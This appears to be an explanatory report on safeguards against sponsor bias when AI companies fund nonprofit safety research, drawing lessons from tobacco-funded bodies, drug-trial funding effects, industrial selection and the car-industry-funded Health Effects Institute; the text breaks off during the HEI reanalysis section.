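# Conflict-of-interest safeguards for nonprofit AI safety research funded by AI companies

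## The conflict of interest and the safeguards meant to contain it

A conflict of interest arises when someone's financial or other stake could sway a judgment that others trust them to make impartially. Companies that sell AI systems create one whenever they pay nonprofits or universities to study whether those systems are safe, because the researchers need the money and the companies have a stake in what they find. Long before AI companies did this, tobacco companies, car makers and drug companies paid outside scientists to study their products, often under rules that were supposed to keep the research honest. The most important safeguards for AI safety research are a research council that picks the projects, an independent advisory board, a right to publish without the company's permission, and a regular outside check for bias.

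In the simplest arrangement, a company (the sponsor) makes a grant to a nonprofit, which hires researchers or passes the money on to university groups. The researchers test the company's models for dangerous behaviour or develop methods for preventing it, then publish their results. A sponsor that also gains commercially from the findings, the methods or the nonprofit's reputation is called a linked company. An AI developer that pays for safety research is almost always a linked company.

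In February 2026, OpenAI granted $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the fund and runs the selection. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised that its money would not influence how the fund picks projects. The institute put the fund's total at £27 million and its first round at 60 grants. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as public bodies and philanthropies. Pooling money from several sponsors is meant to prevent any one of them from threatening the research body by leaving, a threat to which a nonprofit that depends on one company's grant is much more vulnerable.

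### What each side gains

Company funding attracts researchers as much for the access it can bring as for the money. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) lists data, computing power and skilled staff as things that modern AI research needs and a few large companies hold. An outside group can test a released chatbot, but it needs the company's cooperation to inspect an unreleased model or the records of how millions of people use a chatbot. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues severely criticize industry influence in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), but they do not want "an absolute firewall", because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and carries their ideas into real products.

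Philanthropies are another possible source of funding. In its call for proposals, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences gives as a reason for charitable funding that commercial incentives are often weaker for basic safety science than for improving products. But charitable money is sometimes tied to the AI industry too. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of grants from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety nonprofits, depended on the stock-market listings of two AI companies. A nonprofit that refuses grants from AI companies may therefore still have a budget that depends on their share prices.

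The company gets usable methods, a better reputation and a more credible voice when governments write rules. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which first circulated in 2020, compares this with what cigarette makers wanted from universities. It draws four goals from the tobacco literature: to look socially responsible, to influence events and decisions at the universities they funded, to influence the questions individual scientists ask, and to find receptive academics the industry could use. In 1954 the tobacco companies responded to falling public trust with a newspaper advertisement pledging cooperation with health scientists, and with a research council that paid for independent work. The paper argues that technology companies did something similar in the late 2010s, when public opinion turned against them and they began to fund research centres and conferences on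 AI ethics.

They acknowledged several limits to the comparison. They made no claim about technology companies' intent, because there is no record of it like the one litigation produced for tobacco companies. Instead, they argued that the money distorts research whatever the donor intends. They noted that Google had used the same reasoning when it dismissed critical research because a rival, Oracle, funded the group behind it. They also admitted to choosing tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes.

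A further difference, which seems more important for safety research, is that an AI company often wants to know what is wrong with its product, because it can fix the fault and advertise the improvement. Bak-Coleman and colleagues observe that the worst historical cases, such as asbestos and fossil fuels, involved the discovery of problems that companies could not fix and still keep their profits. So the conflict is mild when a study finds that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions and retraining would stop it, but severe when a study suggests that a whole line of products harms teenagers, or that nobody can reliably control models above a certain capability. Safeguards have to work in the severe cases, which may be rare, and even a long record of success in mild cases is weak evidence that they will.

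### Five points of influence

Lisa Bero, who studies research integrity at the University of Colorado, described a "cycle of bias" to the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). Bias can enter when the agenda is set, the method chosen, the study carried out or the results published, and the published results then shape the next agenda. For a research body that depends on a sponsor, the choice of researchers and the decision to renew funding also deserve separate treatment. If method and conduct are combined, there are five points at which bias can enter.

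A sponsor can influence which questions researchers study without altering any results. Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney reviewed 36 articles on corporate influence over research agendas. In 19 of them, industry favoured questions about things it could commercialise, Medical Xpress (2018) reported. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* summarises another study by Fabbri's group, which found that about 40% of projects sponsored by the food industry concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Exercise research is legitimate, but it moves attention from the product to the customer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same shift in social media research, where companies supported studies of how users spread misinformation more readily than studies of how the platforms' design spreads it. An AI company could do the same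 by funding research on misuse by criminals but not on the effects of ordinary use.

The sponsor may also choose the researchers. Since honest researchers disagree about methods, the sponsor can pick those whose methods suit it better, without looking for dishonest ones.

Sponsors have more direct control through study design and access to data. Bero described to the workshop a set of 200 industry-funded drug trials in which sponsors helped design 92%, analyse 73% and report 87%. Of the 80 academic authors who commented, only a third reported having the final say. Even small design decisions can affect the result. When Twitter tested whether notes from users slow the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured engagement only after a note had appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had already happened by then. In technology research, the sponsor may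 also be the only source of data. It can withhold some of the data, supply the data late or attach conditions, and outsiders usually have nothing to check the data against.

A sponsor's most direct control over publication is a veto, the right to stop a result from being published. A right to see the paper first, or to delay it for a fixed time, gives the sponsor less power, although a long enough delay can have the same effect as a veto. Unfavourable studies may also just go unpublished. Of 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain that Bero described, seven were never published, and 11 of the trials involved selective analysis.

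A sponsor that has signed away every other power can still decline to renew its funding without giving a reason. The research body's director can anticipate the sponsor's displeasure and drop a project before anyone objects, leaving no record of the influence. Rules about individual researchers' shareholdings do not address this problem, because the organisation as a whole has the conflict. According to *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research*, a 2026 scoping review, most institutions have no policy that covers such conflicts.

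### The funding effect

Medicine has the best measurements of the combined effect of these influences. The funding effect is the tendency of sponsored studies to reach conclusions that favor the sponsor more often than other studies do. The standard estimate comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues last updated in 2017. The review covers 75 papers, most of which compared company-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded by other sources.

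Sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product's efficacy 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of all independent studies favoured a drug, then, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality for the first figure and low for the second. For harms they had only four papers and an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, too wide to support any conclusion. (The National Academies proceedings render the efficacy figure as "about 30 times more likely". That is a mistake: 1.27 means 27% more often.)

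Lundh and colleagues compared the two sets of studies on standard measures of trial quality, such as random assignment, follow-up and selective reporting. They found no difference, except that the sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means hiding from participants and staff who gets which treatment. Differences in quality on these measures therefore do not explain why the sponsored studies leaned toward favorable results. However, the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers).

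*Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition*, a 2024 article by a researcher whose industry-supported manuscripts had attracted hostile reviews, makes the best argument against treating sponsored work with suspicion. It holds that, short of fraud, any corrupting influence should be visible in a study's protocol, design and analysis, so readers should judge those and ignore who paid. That standard is fair for a single paper but fails for a body of papers, because the Cochrane reviewers examined much of what the article tells readers to examine and still found that results leaned in sponsors' favor.

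Figures from other fields are larger. Bero reported that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely than others to conclude that second-hand smoke was harmless. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (2026) reports that studies with industry ties were 16 times more likely to reach favourable conclusions about meat, though few of the studies had such ties. Bero attributed the similar quality of industry-funded and other drug trials largely to regulation. AI safety research has no comparable regulation of its methods, which is some reason to expect funding to have a bigger effect there than in medicine, but none of these figures can be applied to it directly.

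### Industrial selection

A field's findings can be biased even when each study looks sound. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes one way this can happen, called industrial selection, in which a sponsor funds honest researchers whose methods already tend to give results it likes.

Their example is drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular beats, which takes days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle identified a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth's views did not change, and his funding continued. He published a great deal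 and chaired the manufacturers' conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs. Counting beats became the normal method, even for researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs sharply increased deaths. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of patients, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 research groups each complete one study a year on whether a chatbot harms its users. Fifty use a method that finds harm 60% of the time, and fifty use one that finds it 20% of the time. The first fifty produce 30 findings of harm and the others 10, so 40% of studies find harm. Now a sponsor gives the groups with the 20% method enough money to double their output. They produce 100 studies, 20 of which find harm. The field now has 50 findings of harm in 150 studies, or 33%, even though nobody has cheated or changed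 their mind and every study has been published.

The problem gets worse if productive groups train more students. If new researchers take up each method in proportion to its share of the studies, then after a full turnover about 33 groups use the method that finds harm 60% of the time and 67 use the one that finds it 20% of the time. The share of studies that find harm then drops to about 28% if the sponsor keeps paying, and stays near 33% if it leaves. The example does not settle which method is right. The sponsor may have backed the more accurate one, but only by luck, because it was not selecting for accuracy.

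Holman and Bruner tested the idea in a simulation of 20 researchers who choose between a treatment that works 50% of the time and a drug that works 45% of the time. The researchers update their beliefs correctly on the evidence and are indifferent to money, but they use different methods, some of which overstate how well the drug works. A sponsor pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates it by a set margin. Even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better treatment. Differences in method did some of this harm even without a sponsor, and when all the researchers used the same method, the sponsor had no basis for choosing among them.

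They then added a public funder, which produced the most important result for designing safeguards. When the public funder rewarded the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because the sponsor's money had helped them become productive. It improved matters only when it ignored sponsor-funded work in judging applicants. A small simulation cannot show how large the effect is in any real field, but it does show that even choosing on merit can pass along a sponsor's preference.

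### What the four safeguards can reach

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, a scoping review of biomedicine, concludes that disclosure policies often fail to reduce the risk and that there is little or no research on alternatives. The evidence for stronger safeguards therefore comes mostly from cases and from reasoning about who holds which powers.

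A research council sets the research agenda and chooses which projects to fund. On an independent advisory board, outside experts advise or scrutinise the research body, usually without power to bind it. Publication without a veto means the sponsor has no right to block a result, although it may keep a right to read the paper first or delay it for a fixed period. In a bias review, outsiders check periodically, ideally every year, whether the body's choice of topics, methods and published results favours its sponsor.

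| Point of influence | Research council | Independent advisory board | Publication without veto | Bias review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Decides, within the remit the sponsor agreed to fund | Can object | No reach | Can detect a lean afterwards |
| Choice of researchers | Decides | Can object | No reach | Can detect a lean if it compares methods |
| Study design and data access | Can approve designs, cannot compel the company to hand over data | Can ask for data | No reach | Can record refusals and gaps |
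| Publication | Little reach | Can protest, publicly if its terms allow | Removes the power to block; delay may remain | Can record delays and abandoned papers |
| Renewal of funding | No reach unless the sponsor commits money in advance | No reach | No reach | Can report a threat, cannot prevent it |

The research council has the most power of the four, so its membership deserves the most scrutiny. If the sponsor appoints the members, the conflict of interest moves to the council. An independent council can still run into the problem that Holman and Bruner describe if it ranks applicants by publications that the sponsor funded. It would do better to deliberately fund rival methods for the same question.

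Advisory boards vary so much that a reader can infer little from the name. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, launched an expert council in 2025 to support its independence. Partnership on AI's chief executive chairs the council, and the founding members it lists include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft donated the money to set up the council, according to an earlier announcement by Partnership on AI (2024). Most of the council's members come from universities and other nonprofits, and it may give excellent advice, but it is in no position to act as a check on the organisation's sponsors. A separate funding rule probably does more to limit sponsors' influence. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page states that it treats its primary corporate funding as general support not tied to a project, so that a company cannot buy a particular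 programme. This protects the agenda from earmarks, but a company can still stop giving.

Freedom to publish is the easiest safeguard to write into a contract and to verify, and companies that hold the data give up fairly little by granting it. It protects researchers' right to publish what they find, but those findings can still be misleading if the sponsor chose the question or supplied an incomplete dataset.

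None of the four safeguards controls whether a company renews its funding. A nonprofit can reduce its dependence on renewal by securing several years' money in advance, an endowment, or a pool with enough sponsors that it can withstand losing one.

### What a bias review would have to examine

Reviewers who read only the published papers will miss most of the problem. *Reviewing ecosystems of evidence* (2026) describes an overview of research on vaping among young people in which only one of the included reviews earned a "high" confidence rating on a standard quality checklist, and that review had clear links to a tobacco multinational. Reviewers also need internal records, four kinds in particular.

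The list of declined projects comes first, with the reason for each refusal and the method each applicant proposed, because agenda-setting and industrial selection show up there. If the rejected proposals shared a method that tends to find harm, a reviewer would learn more from that pattern than from any single paper. The list should also include ideas that staff dropped before formally proposing them, as far as anyone can reconstruct them.

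The number of reassuring results in a single year is one of the least informative measures of funder bias, though it is the most obvious one to count. If a nonprofit publishes 20 studies a year on questions where independent researchers reach reassuring answers half the time, a funding effect as large as the one in drug trials would raise its expected number of reassuring results from 10 to about 13. An unbiased nonprofit would reach 13 or more by chance about one year in eight. To detect a bias of that size with reasonable confidence, a reviewer would need roughly a hundred studies, or five years of output, and a trustworthy independent baseline. Annual reviews should therefore keep a running count, and nobody should treat one clean year as proof that the nonprofit is unbiased.

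Delays are more informative because a reviewer can compare how long favourable and unfavourable papers took from first draft to publication, and can ask who requested each pause. A log of these delays should also record requests for data or model access that the company refused or answered late.

The last item is staff ties, which include past and future jobs at the sponsor, shares, consulting fees and earlier grants, for managers and council members as well as researchers. Outsiders have to piece these together slowly from public sources, but a nonprofit can require its people to report them. It can also give the reviewers a fixed term, pay them from money the sponsor has already handed over, and let them publish without permission from the sponsor or the nonprofit, because a review that the sponsor can cancel has the same weakness as the research it checks.

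## Tobacco industry research bodies: a respected scientific board and a single-company foundation

Cigarette makers announced a research council in their 1954 advertisement and had reputable outside scientists judge its grants. In 2017, Philip Morris International began funding a new research foundation under a contract that promised freedom from the company's influence. AI companies now offer nonprofits both kinds of protection, but the tobacco versions are much better documented because lawsuits opened the council's files and the foundation published its bylaws and funding contract.

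### The Council for Tobacco Research

Seven cigarette companies and seven other tobacco businesses and growers' groups founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in January 1954. Ten years later it became the Council for Tobacco Research, or CTR. According to the review *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John W. Hill had persuaded the companies' chiefs that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, because research could be used to create doubt about whether smoking caused disease.

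The most detailed inside account of CTR is *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, the sworn testimony that its last scientific director gave as a defence witness for the tobacco companies. CTR had no laboratory of its own. Scientists at medical schools, hospitals and research institutes applied for grants, and the members of its Scientific Advisory Board rated the applications. The scientific director then used the ratings to decide which projects to fund and how much to give them. Although it was called advisory, the board did most of what a research council does. Its members were respected scientists. Michael Brennan, for instance, was an oncologist who ran the Michigan Cancer Foundation, and others came from the US government's National Cancer Institute.

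The companies kept control of CTR's budget through its board of directors, which set it annually. For many years each cigarette maker had two seats on the board, and until 1991 every chairman was a retired tobacco executive. Testifying for the defence, McAllister said that the directors let the scientists choose the grants, with one exception that he knew of. In 1978 the directors authorised CTR's lawyers to check that projects fell within its legally permitted activities. For several years those lawyers, who he understood also represented one or more of the companies, reviewed some of the applications.

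Several rival tobacco companies jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), an arrangement similar to the pooled funds that now pay for some AI safety research. Pooling the money did little to protect CTR's independence, because the companies all wanted its research to reach the same conclusion about smoking.

### How special projects went round the board

From 1966 to 1990, CTR also paid for what it called special projects. Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone report in *Philip Morris International-funded ‘Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’*, a 2018 article that compares the later foundation with CTR, that tobacco industry lawyers, not the scientific board, reviewed these projects. A scientist whose work might help the companies in court or in the press could therefore get money from an organisation with a distinguished board without that board comparing the proposal with others.

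Both the government and the judge in the main federal case linked the special projects to litigation. The US Department of Justice (2003) grouped them with "witness development" in its proposed findings. Judge Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, covered them under the heading of research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, between a section on developing witnesses and one on the lawyers' special accounts.

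McAllister called the grants the core of CTR's research programme and listed the special projects separately, as work whose funding CTR "administered". The distinction may be fair to the board's scientists, who were not responsible for what the lawyers chose. But it also means that they could not have improved the special projects, even though their reputation could still make those projects look respectable.

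The grant programme itself favoured research on the biology of disease. McAllister's examples were how cancers form, how arteries harden and how nicotine acts. The defence also pointed to grantees' papers that linked smoking to disease, and to the Surgeon General's citations of CTR-funded work. These are good evidence against a charge of censorship, but the research could still have served as a distraction. Research into how tumours start can continue for decades after doctors know that cigarettes cause them, and meanwhile a company can say that the question is still open. Kessler found that the Surgeon General's 1964 report already represented a scientific consensus that smoking causes disease.

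Eight years after that report, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's public relations body, described its approach in an internal memo as "a holding strategy". The strategy was to create doubt about the health charge without actually denying it, while encouraging scientific research, according to the court's opinion as excerpted by SourceWatch. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that the industry also promoted research into asbestos as a cause of lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so those studies could be sound and still help sell cigarettes, and, as in industrial selection, nobody had to corrupt the researchers.

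### The settlements and the federal ruling

CTR closed because its sponsors agreed to close it while settling lawsuits. In June 1997, the cigarette makers promised a group of state attorneys general to support legislation under which the companies would dissolve CTR. The legislation failed, but CTR had already stopped awarding new grants. The settlement of Minnesota's lawsuit in May 1998 required the companies to dissolve CTR, as did the Master Settlement Agreement with other states later that year. CTR formally dissolved on 6 November 1998 and finished paying its existing grants by March 1999.

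According to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023), the settlements also ended the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which the industry had created in the 1980s to mislead the public about second-hand smoke. The Center, too, had combined peer-reviewed grants with special projects that its scientific board did not review.

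In a 1,742-page federal ruling in August 2006, Kessler found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken racketeering laws, as California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported. She held that they had falsely denied and minimised the dangers of smoking for decades, and had defrauded consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents, according to the summary in SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*. An appeals court upheld the relevant parts in 2009.

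The special projects had ended 16 years before the ruling. CTR had reported publicly on its grants since 1956 and had sent the reports to every US medical school, but outsiders needed internal files to understand what the lawyers had done. Litigation eventually put more than 1.6 million pages of CTR's documents online. Few nonprofits will face that much scrutiny, which is one reason to give reviewers access to internal records from the start.

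### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The federal court's order barred US tobacco companies from creating such bodies again, but it did not bind Philip Morris International, which for technical reasons had not been a party to the case. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* recounts that Derek Yach, a former head of the World Health Organization's tobacco programme, announced the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World on 13 September 2017. Philip Morris International pledged it $80 million a year for 12 years, or $960 million in all. The Tobacco Tactics page *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, from a University of Bath research group that tracks the industry, put the annual sum at about 1% of the company's profits.

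The Foundation promised to support research into tobacco harm reduction, which means moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. It also promised to help tobacco farmers find other crops. Philip Morris International sells heated tobacco, so it was clearly a linked company.

The Foundation's certificate of incorporation committed it to research free from the influence of any commercial entity that the results might affect. The original pledge agreement excluded influence "whether direct or indirect" from Philip Morris International, its affiliates, employees or agents. The Foundation claimed on its website to have an independent research agenda, ownership of its data, freedom to publish and protection against conflicts of interest. Yach told the secretariat of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty that these documents had "fully insulated"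 the Foundation from the industry.

**The research agenda.** The company had to keep paying only if the Foundation left its stated purpose unchanged and worked exclusively within it. Lawyers at the McCabe Centre, an Australian institute for law and cancer, pointed out that a change of direction could cost the Foundation whatever remained of the $960 million. The change would also have needed the votes of two-thirds of the directors, according to Tobacco Tactics. The centre read the stated purpose as excluding work on preventing people from starting to smoke, or on helping them quit without a replacement product. That reading may be slightly too strict, since the purpose included research on "how to best achieve a smoke-free world". But a board that tested the limits of that phrase would have risked the Foundation's entire income, so the company would not have needed a veto to discourage such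 work.

**The choice of projects.** The board of directors oversaw every stage of grant-making. A director had to chair the Science Oversight Committee, and the board could remove the committee's members at any time without cause. Van der Eijk and colleagues could not tell from the bylaws whether the committee would decide on grants at all. Yach had chosen the first directors himself, and in December 2017 a grant committee consisted of Yach and one other director. By July 2018, both directors with medical or health expertise had left. On paper, this was a weaker scientific check than the one in CTR's grant programme.

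Yach said that no director could have ties to tobacco companies, but van der Eijk and colleagues found no such rule in the documents. The bylaws required directors to disclose financial interests, including shares in tobacco companies, but let directors without a stake in the matter vote to waive a conflict of interest. No one outside the Foundation had to review the decision. The conflict-of-interest policy also did not cover friendships, scientific collaborations and other non-financial ties.

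Freedom to publish seems to have been the most reliable of the promises. Van der Eijk and colleagues identified no clause that let the company block a paper, and the Foundation's grantees published freely. But readers often could not tell who had paid for the research. Legg and colleagues found several articles that did not explicitly declare the Foundation's funding, and others that named the Foundation but not Philip Morris International. An article in a British general practice journal said that neither its author nor the author's employer had received tobacco industry funding. The journal's *Correction* (2021) disclosed that the employer had received grants from the Foundation.

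The journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* went further in 2020 by publishing nine articles on the tobacco treaty, all by the Foundation's grantees or staff. Both the editor-in-chief and the guest editor had undeclared financial links to the Foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine articles because of "credible concerns" about how the journal had handled them. A right to publish does little to protect readers if a second organisation's name hides the sponsor's.

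In September 2020, the Foundation and the company amended their agreement. They changed its promise of freedom from influence to one of freedom from "improper influence", and added that nothing in the agreement prohibited the Foundation from exchanging information with the company. Joanna Cohen and six colleagues argued in BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021) that the change made the Foundation's lack of independence clear. Legg and colleagues took it to suggest that the company exerted influence and reserved the right to do so. The wording better supports the claim that the company reserved the right than the claim that it exerted influence. The amendment also shows that a sponsor and a research body that depends on it can renegotiate a promise of independence with no outsider in a position to object.

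### The Foundation's defence

Yach described the arrangement "less as a conflict of interest than a confluence of interest", because both the company and the public would gain if smoking did less harm. This argument has some merit. Some of the newer products may well be less dangerous than cigarettes, and Legg and colleagues expressly declined to judge whether they can help. If switching saves lives, a company that sells the alternatives has a good reason to pay for research that shows it. The company's interests diverge from the public's when the evidence favours higher taxes, plain packaging or quitting nicotine altogether. Philip Morris International was still selling cigarettes and opposing provisions of the tobacco treaty.

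The Foundation also said that it met criteria for acceptable tobacco-funded research that Cohen and others had published in 2009, which included transparency and an independent agenda. Cohen and her co-authors replied that it did not meet them. The Foundation compared itself to the Truth Initiative, an American anti-smoking nonprofit, but the Truth Initiative's money came from the tobacco companies' legal settlement with the states. The companies could not withhold those payments, and they had not negotiated the terms with the nonprofit's future president.

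The Foundation's spending gives the defence only modest support. It spent almost a third of its $80 million budget for 2019 on salaries, public relations and legal fees, according to BMJ. Tobacco Tactics found that only about one in six of the grantees on that year's tax return appeared to be based at academic institutions. The grant list of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World (2021) includes a study of what impedes the adoption of "reduced-risk products" in four low- and middle-income countries. A public health agency might want this information, but a manufacturer would also want it to help sell the products.

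Legg and colleagues carried out the fullest test of the research itself. They collected more than 700 items over four years and compared them with known corporate strategies for influencing science. They looked for seven kinds of "safe" research, such as work that blames individuals for a product's harms or treats an industry's products as the solution, and found examples of all seven. One survey had questions for smokers about coffee, meals and the company of other smokers, but none about advertising or packaging. Some literature reviews relied on industry-funded studies without disclosing the funding.

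This is good evidence that the Foundation's output suited its sponsor, but it doesn't show how strongly. The researchers looked for particular patterns, recorded whether each one appeared, and had no comparison group of independently funded papers. They made no claim about anyone's intentions. A former employee alleged in a 2021 lawsuit that the Foundation was doing the tobacco industry's bidding, but the parties settled within six months and no court ruled on the claim.

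The critics had commitments of their own. Cohen and several of her co-authors had funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies, which campaigns against tobacco use, and the Bath group produced both Tobacco Tactics and the four-year study. These commitments matter more for judgments about tone or motive than for the clauses in the bylaws and the pledge agreement, which anyone can read.

### The World Health Organization's refusal

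The World Health Organization (WHO) announced in September 2017 that it would not work with the Foundation and urged governments to do the same. Its tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, requires member countries to protect health policy from the industry's commercial interests. *Heated tobacco products* reports that in January 2018 the deans of 17 public health schools in the United States and Canada also refused to collaborate, because they regarded the Foundation's money as tobacco money.

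A year later the Foundation wrote to WHO's executive board to propose working together. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, rejected the proposal in front of the board, according to *Public health round-up*. The charity BRAC Bangladesh returned a grant, and the University of Cape Town said it would accept no more grants from the Foundation.

*The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the rejection entirely to the Foundation's funding structure, not its specific positions. This blunt rule helped to strip the board of the expertise that critics said it lacked, because one of the two directors with medical or health expertise, Marian Jacobs, resigned after what the board's minutes called "pressure and personal attacks from critics". The boycott also denied Philip Morris International much of the respectability it might have hoped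 to gain, which none of the Foundation's own rules was designed to do. Public health bodies could boycott the Foundation because they did not need the company's money or data. AI safety researchers who need access to a company's unreleased models would find a boycott much harder to keep up.

### The cuts and the break with the company

Philip Morris International funded its 12-year pledge at the original level for only two years. It paid $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022, according to tax returns examined by Tobacco Tactics. The 2022 payment was the minimum under the agreement, which by then allowed up to $35 million. In September 2020, the month the pledge was amended, the Foundation's website showed that the organization had lost 14 people, about 38% of its staff, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World People*.

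No published evidence shows that the company cut the money to punish the Foundation. It may have decided that it was getting too little for $80 million a year. The effect on the Foundation's independence is similar either way, because its managers now knew that the company could cut the budget by almost half and that they had no other donor to make up the difference. Until June 2020, the Foundation said that it expected funding from other sources. After that, it said only that it might seek some.

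Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International ends funding commitment* reported that the Foundation announced the end of the pledge in October 2023. The company made a final payment of $122.5 million, enough for seven years at the 2022 rate, on top of the $17.5 million it had paid that July. If it paid the full $80 million in both 2018 and 2019, it contributed about $400 million in total, or 42% of the original pledge.

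The Foundation appointed a new president, Clifford Douglas, who had led tobacco control work at the American Cancer Society. In May 2024 it renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. It put most of its remaining money from the company into corporate bonds and US Treasury securities, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*.

WHO repeated its refusal in June 2024. *Analysis of Global Action to End Smoking’s Tax Returns* (2025), by STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, called the renamed body "business as usual" because it was still spending the company's money on work that supported the industry's interests. The analysis overlooks that, since the final payment, the company can no longer threaten to withhold next year's grant, a protection the organisation's bylaws never provided. But one sponsor's money had already paid for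 the Foundation's leadership and sustained its network of grantees for six years, and those do not change when the payments stop.

CTR's history shows that a sound board does not help if payments can bypass it. A company-funded research body therefore needs a rule that every payment in its name, including any that lawyers request, goes through the same board and appears on the same public list. The Foundation was independent on paper but still depended on one funder. Its contract would have protected it better if the company had paid several years' funding upfront, with no right to take it back if the research turned to cigarette taxes.

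## Two research bodies paid for by car makers: the Health Effects Institute and EUGT

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, has sponsors with opposing interests. It has traditionally received about half its money from vehicle and engine makers and half from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits what those vehicles may emit. By contrast, the companies that funded the Council for Tobacco Research were rivals but all hoped for the same answer about smoking.

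The European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, known by its German initials, EUGT, was a German body that studied exhaust from 2007 to 2017 with funding only from industry. Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW paid for it. All three also appear among the sponsors in the Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), so the difference between the two bodies' records is hard to attribute to the companies' character.

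### How a study passes through HEI

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of talks in 1978 and 1979 between the head of the EPA and the car industry's chief executives. According to HEI's slides, they wanted "a better way to produce science we can trust". Car makers had reason to doubt research funded by the EPA, which had at least as much reason to doubt research funded by car makers. HEI opened in 1980 and has since funded more than 390 projects, by its own count.

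The slides describe how HEI chooses its board and committees, and the Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes* covers the later stages:

1. The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors agree on a board of directors. The board then appoints two committees of scientists, and the sponsors have no right to approve the members.
2. The Research Committee consults the sponsors, other government bodies, nonprofits and scientists about priorities, which go into a five-year plan.
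3. The committee picks a subject and HEI issues an open call for applications. A temporary panel judges their scientific quality, the committee recommends a set that fits together as a programme, and the board makes the final decision after checking that the selection was sound and independent.
4. The committee and HEI's staff follow each study through progress reports, workshops and site visits. The committee's involvement ends when the researchers hand in their final report.
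5. The Review Committee, which has had no part in choosing or supervising the study, writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
6. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, free of charge and whatever the result, with a summary for non-scientists.

The sponsors have a say in only the first two of the six steps. Even in the first, neither side can fill the board with its own allies, because the other side has to agree to the board's membership.

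Separating the two committees addresses a conflict of interest that has little to do with money. Scientists who chose a study and guided it for several years will want to have chosen well. That makes them poor judges of whether it worked, so the study is judged by the Review Committee, which has no such stake.

HEI's publication rule also goes further than the freedom to publish that universities usually ask for. A researcher who is free to publish may still drop a dull result, or fail to get a flawed study into a journal. HEI publishes its own series of reports, so it does not need a journal to accept a study, and it can print a weak one along with a description of its weaknesses.

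### The reanalysis of the Six Cities and American Cancer Society studies

HEI's best-known project grew out of a dispute over two studies by other researchers. In the Six Cities Study, a Harvard team followed 8,111 adults in the north-eastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. After the team allowed for smoking and other risks, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The second study used data on 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society (ACS) had followed from 1982 to 1989. In the 50 cities with measurements of fine particles, it found that death rates were 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Fine particles are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, and burning fuel is a large source of them.

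The EPA relied partly on these two studies when it set new national limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists demanded the original data so that others could check them. Harvard and the ACS had promised their participants confidentiality, and some people objected that the data were also the researchers' intellectual property. In April 1997 the dean for academic affairs at Harvard's school of public health asked HEI for an independent reanalysis, and the ACS later asked HEI to include its study.

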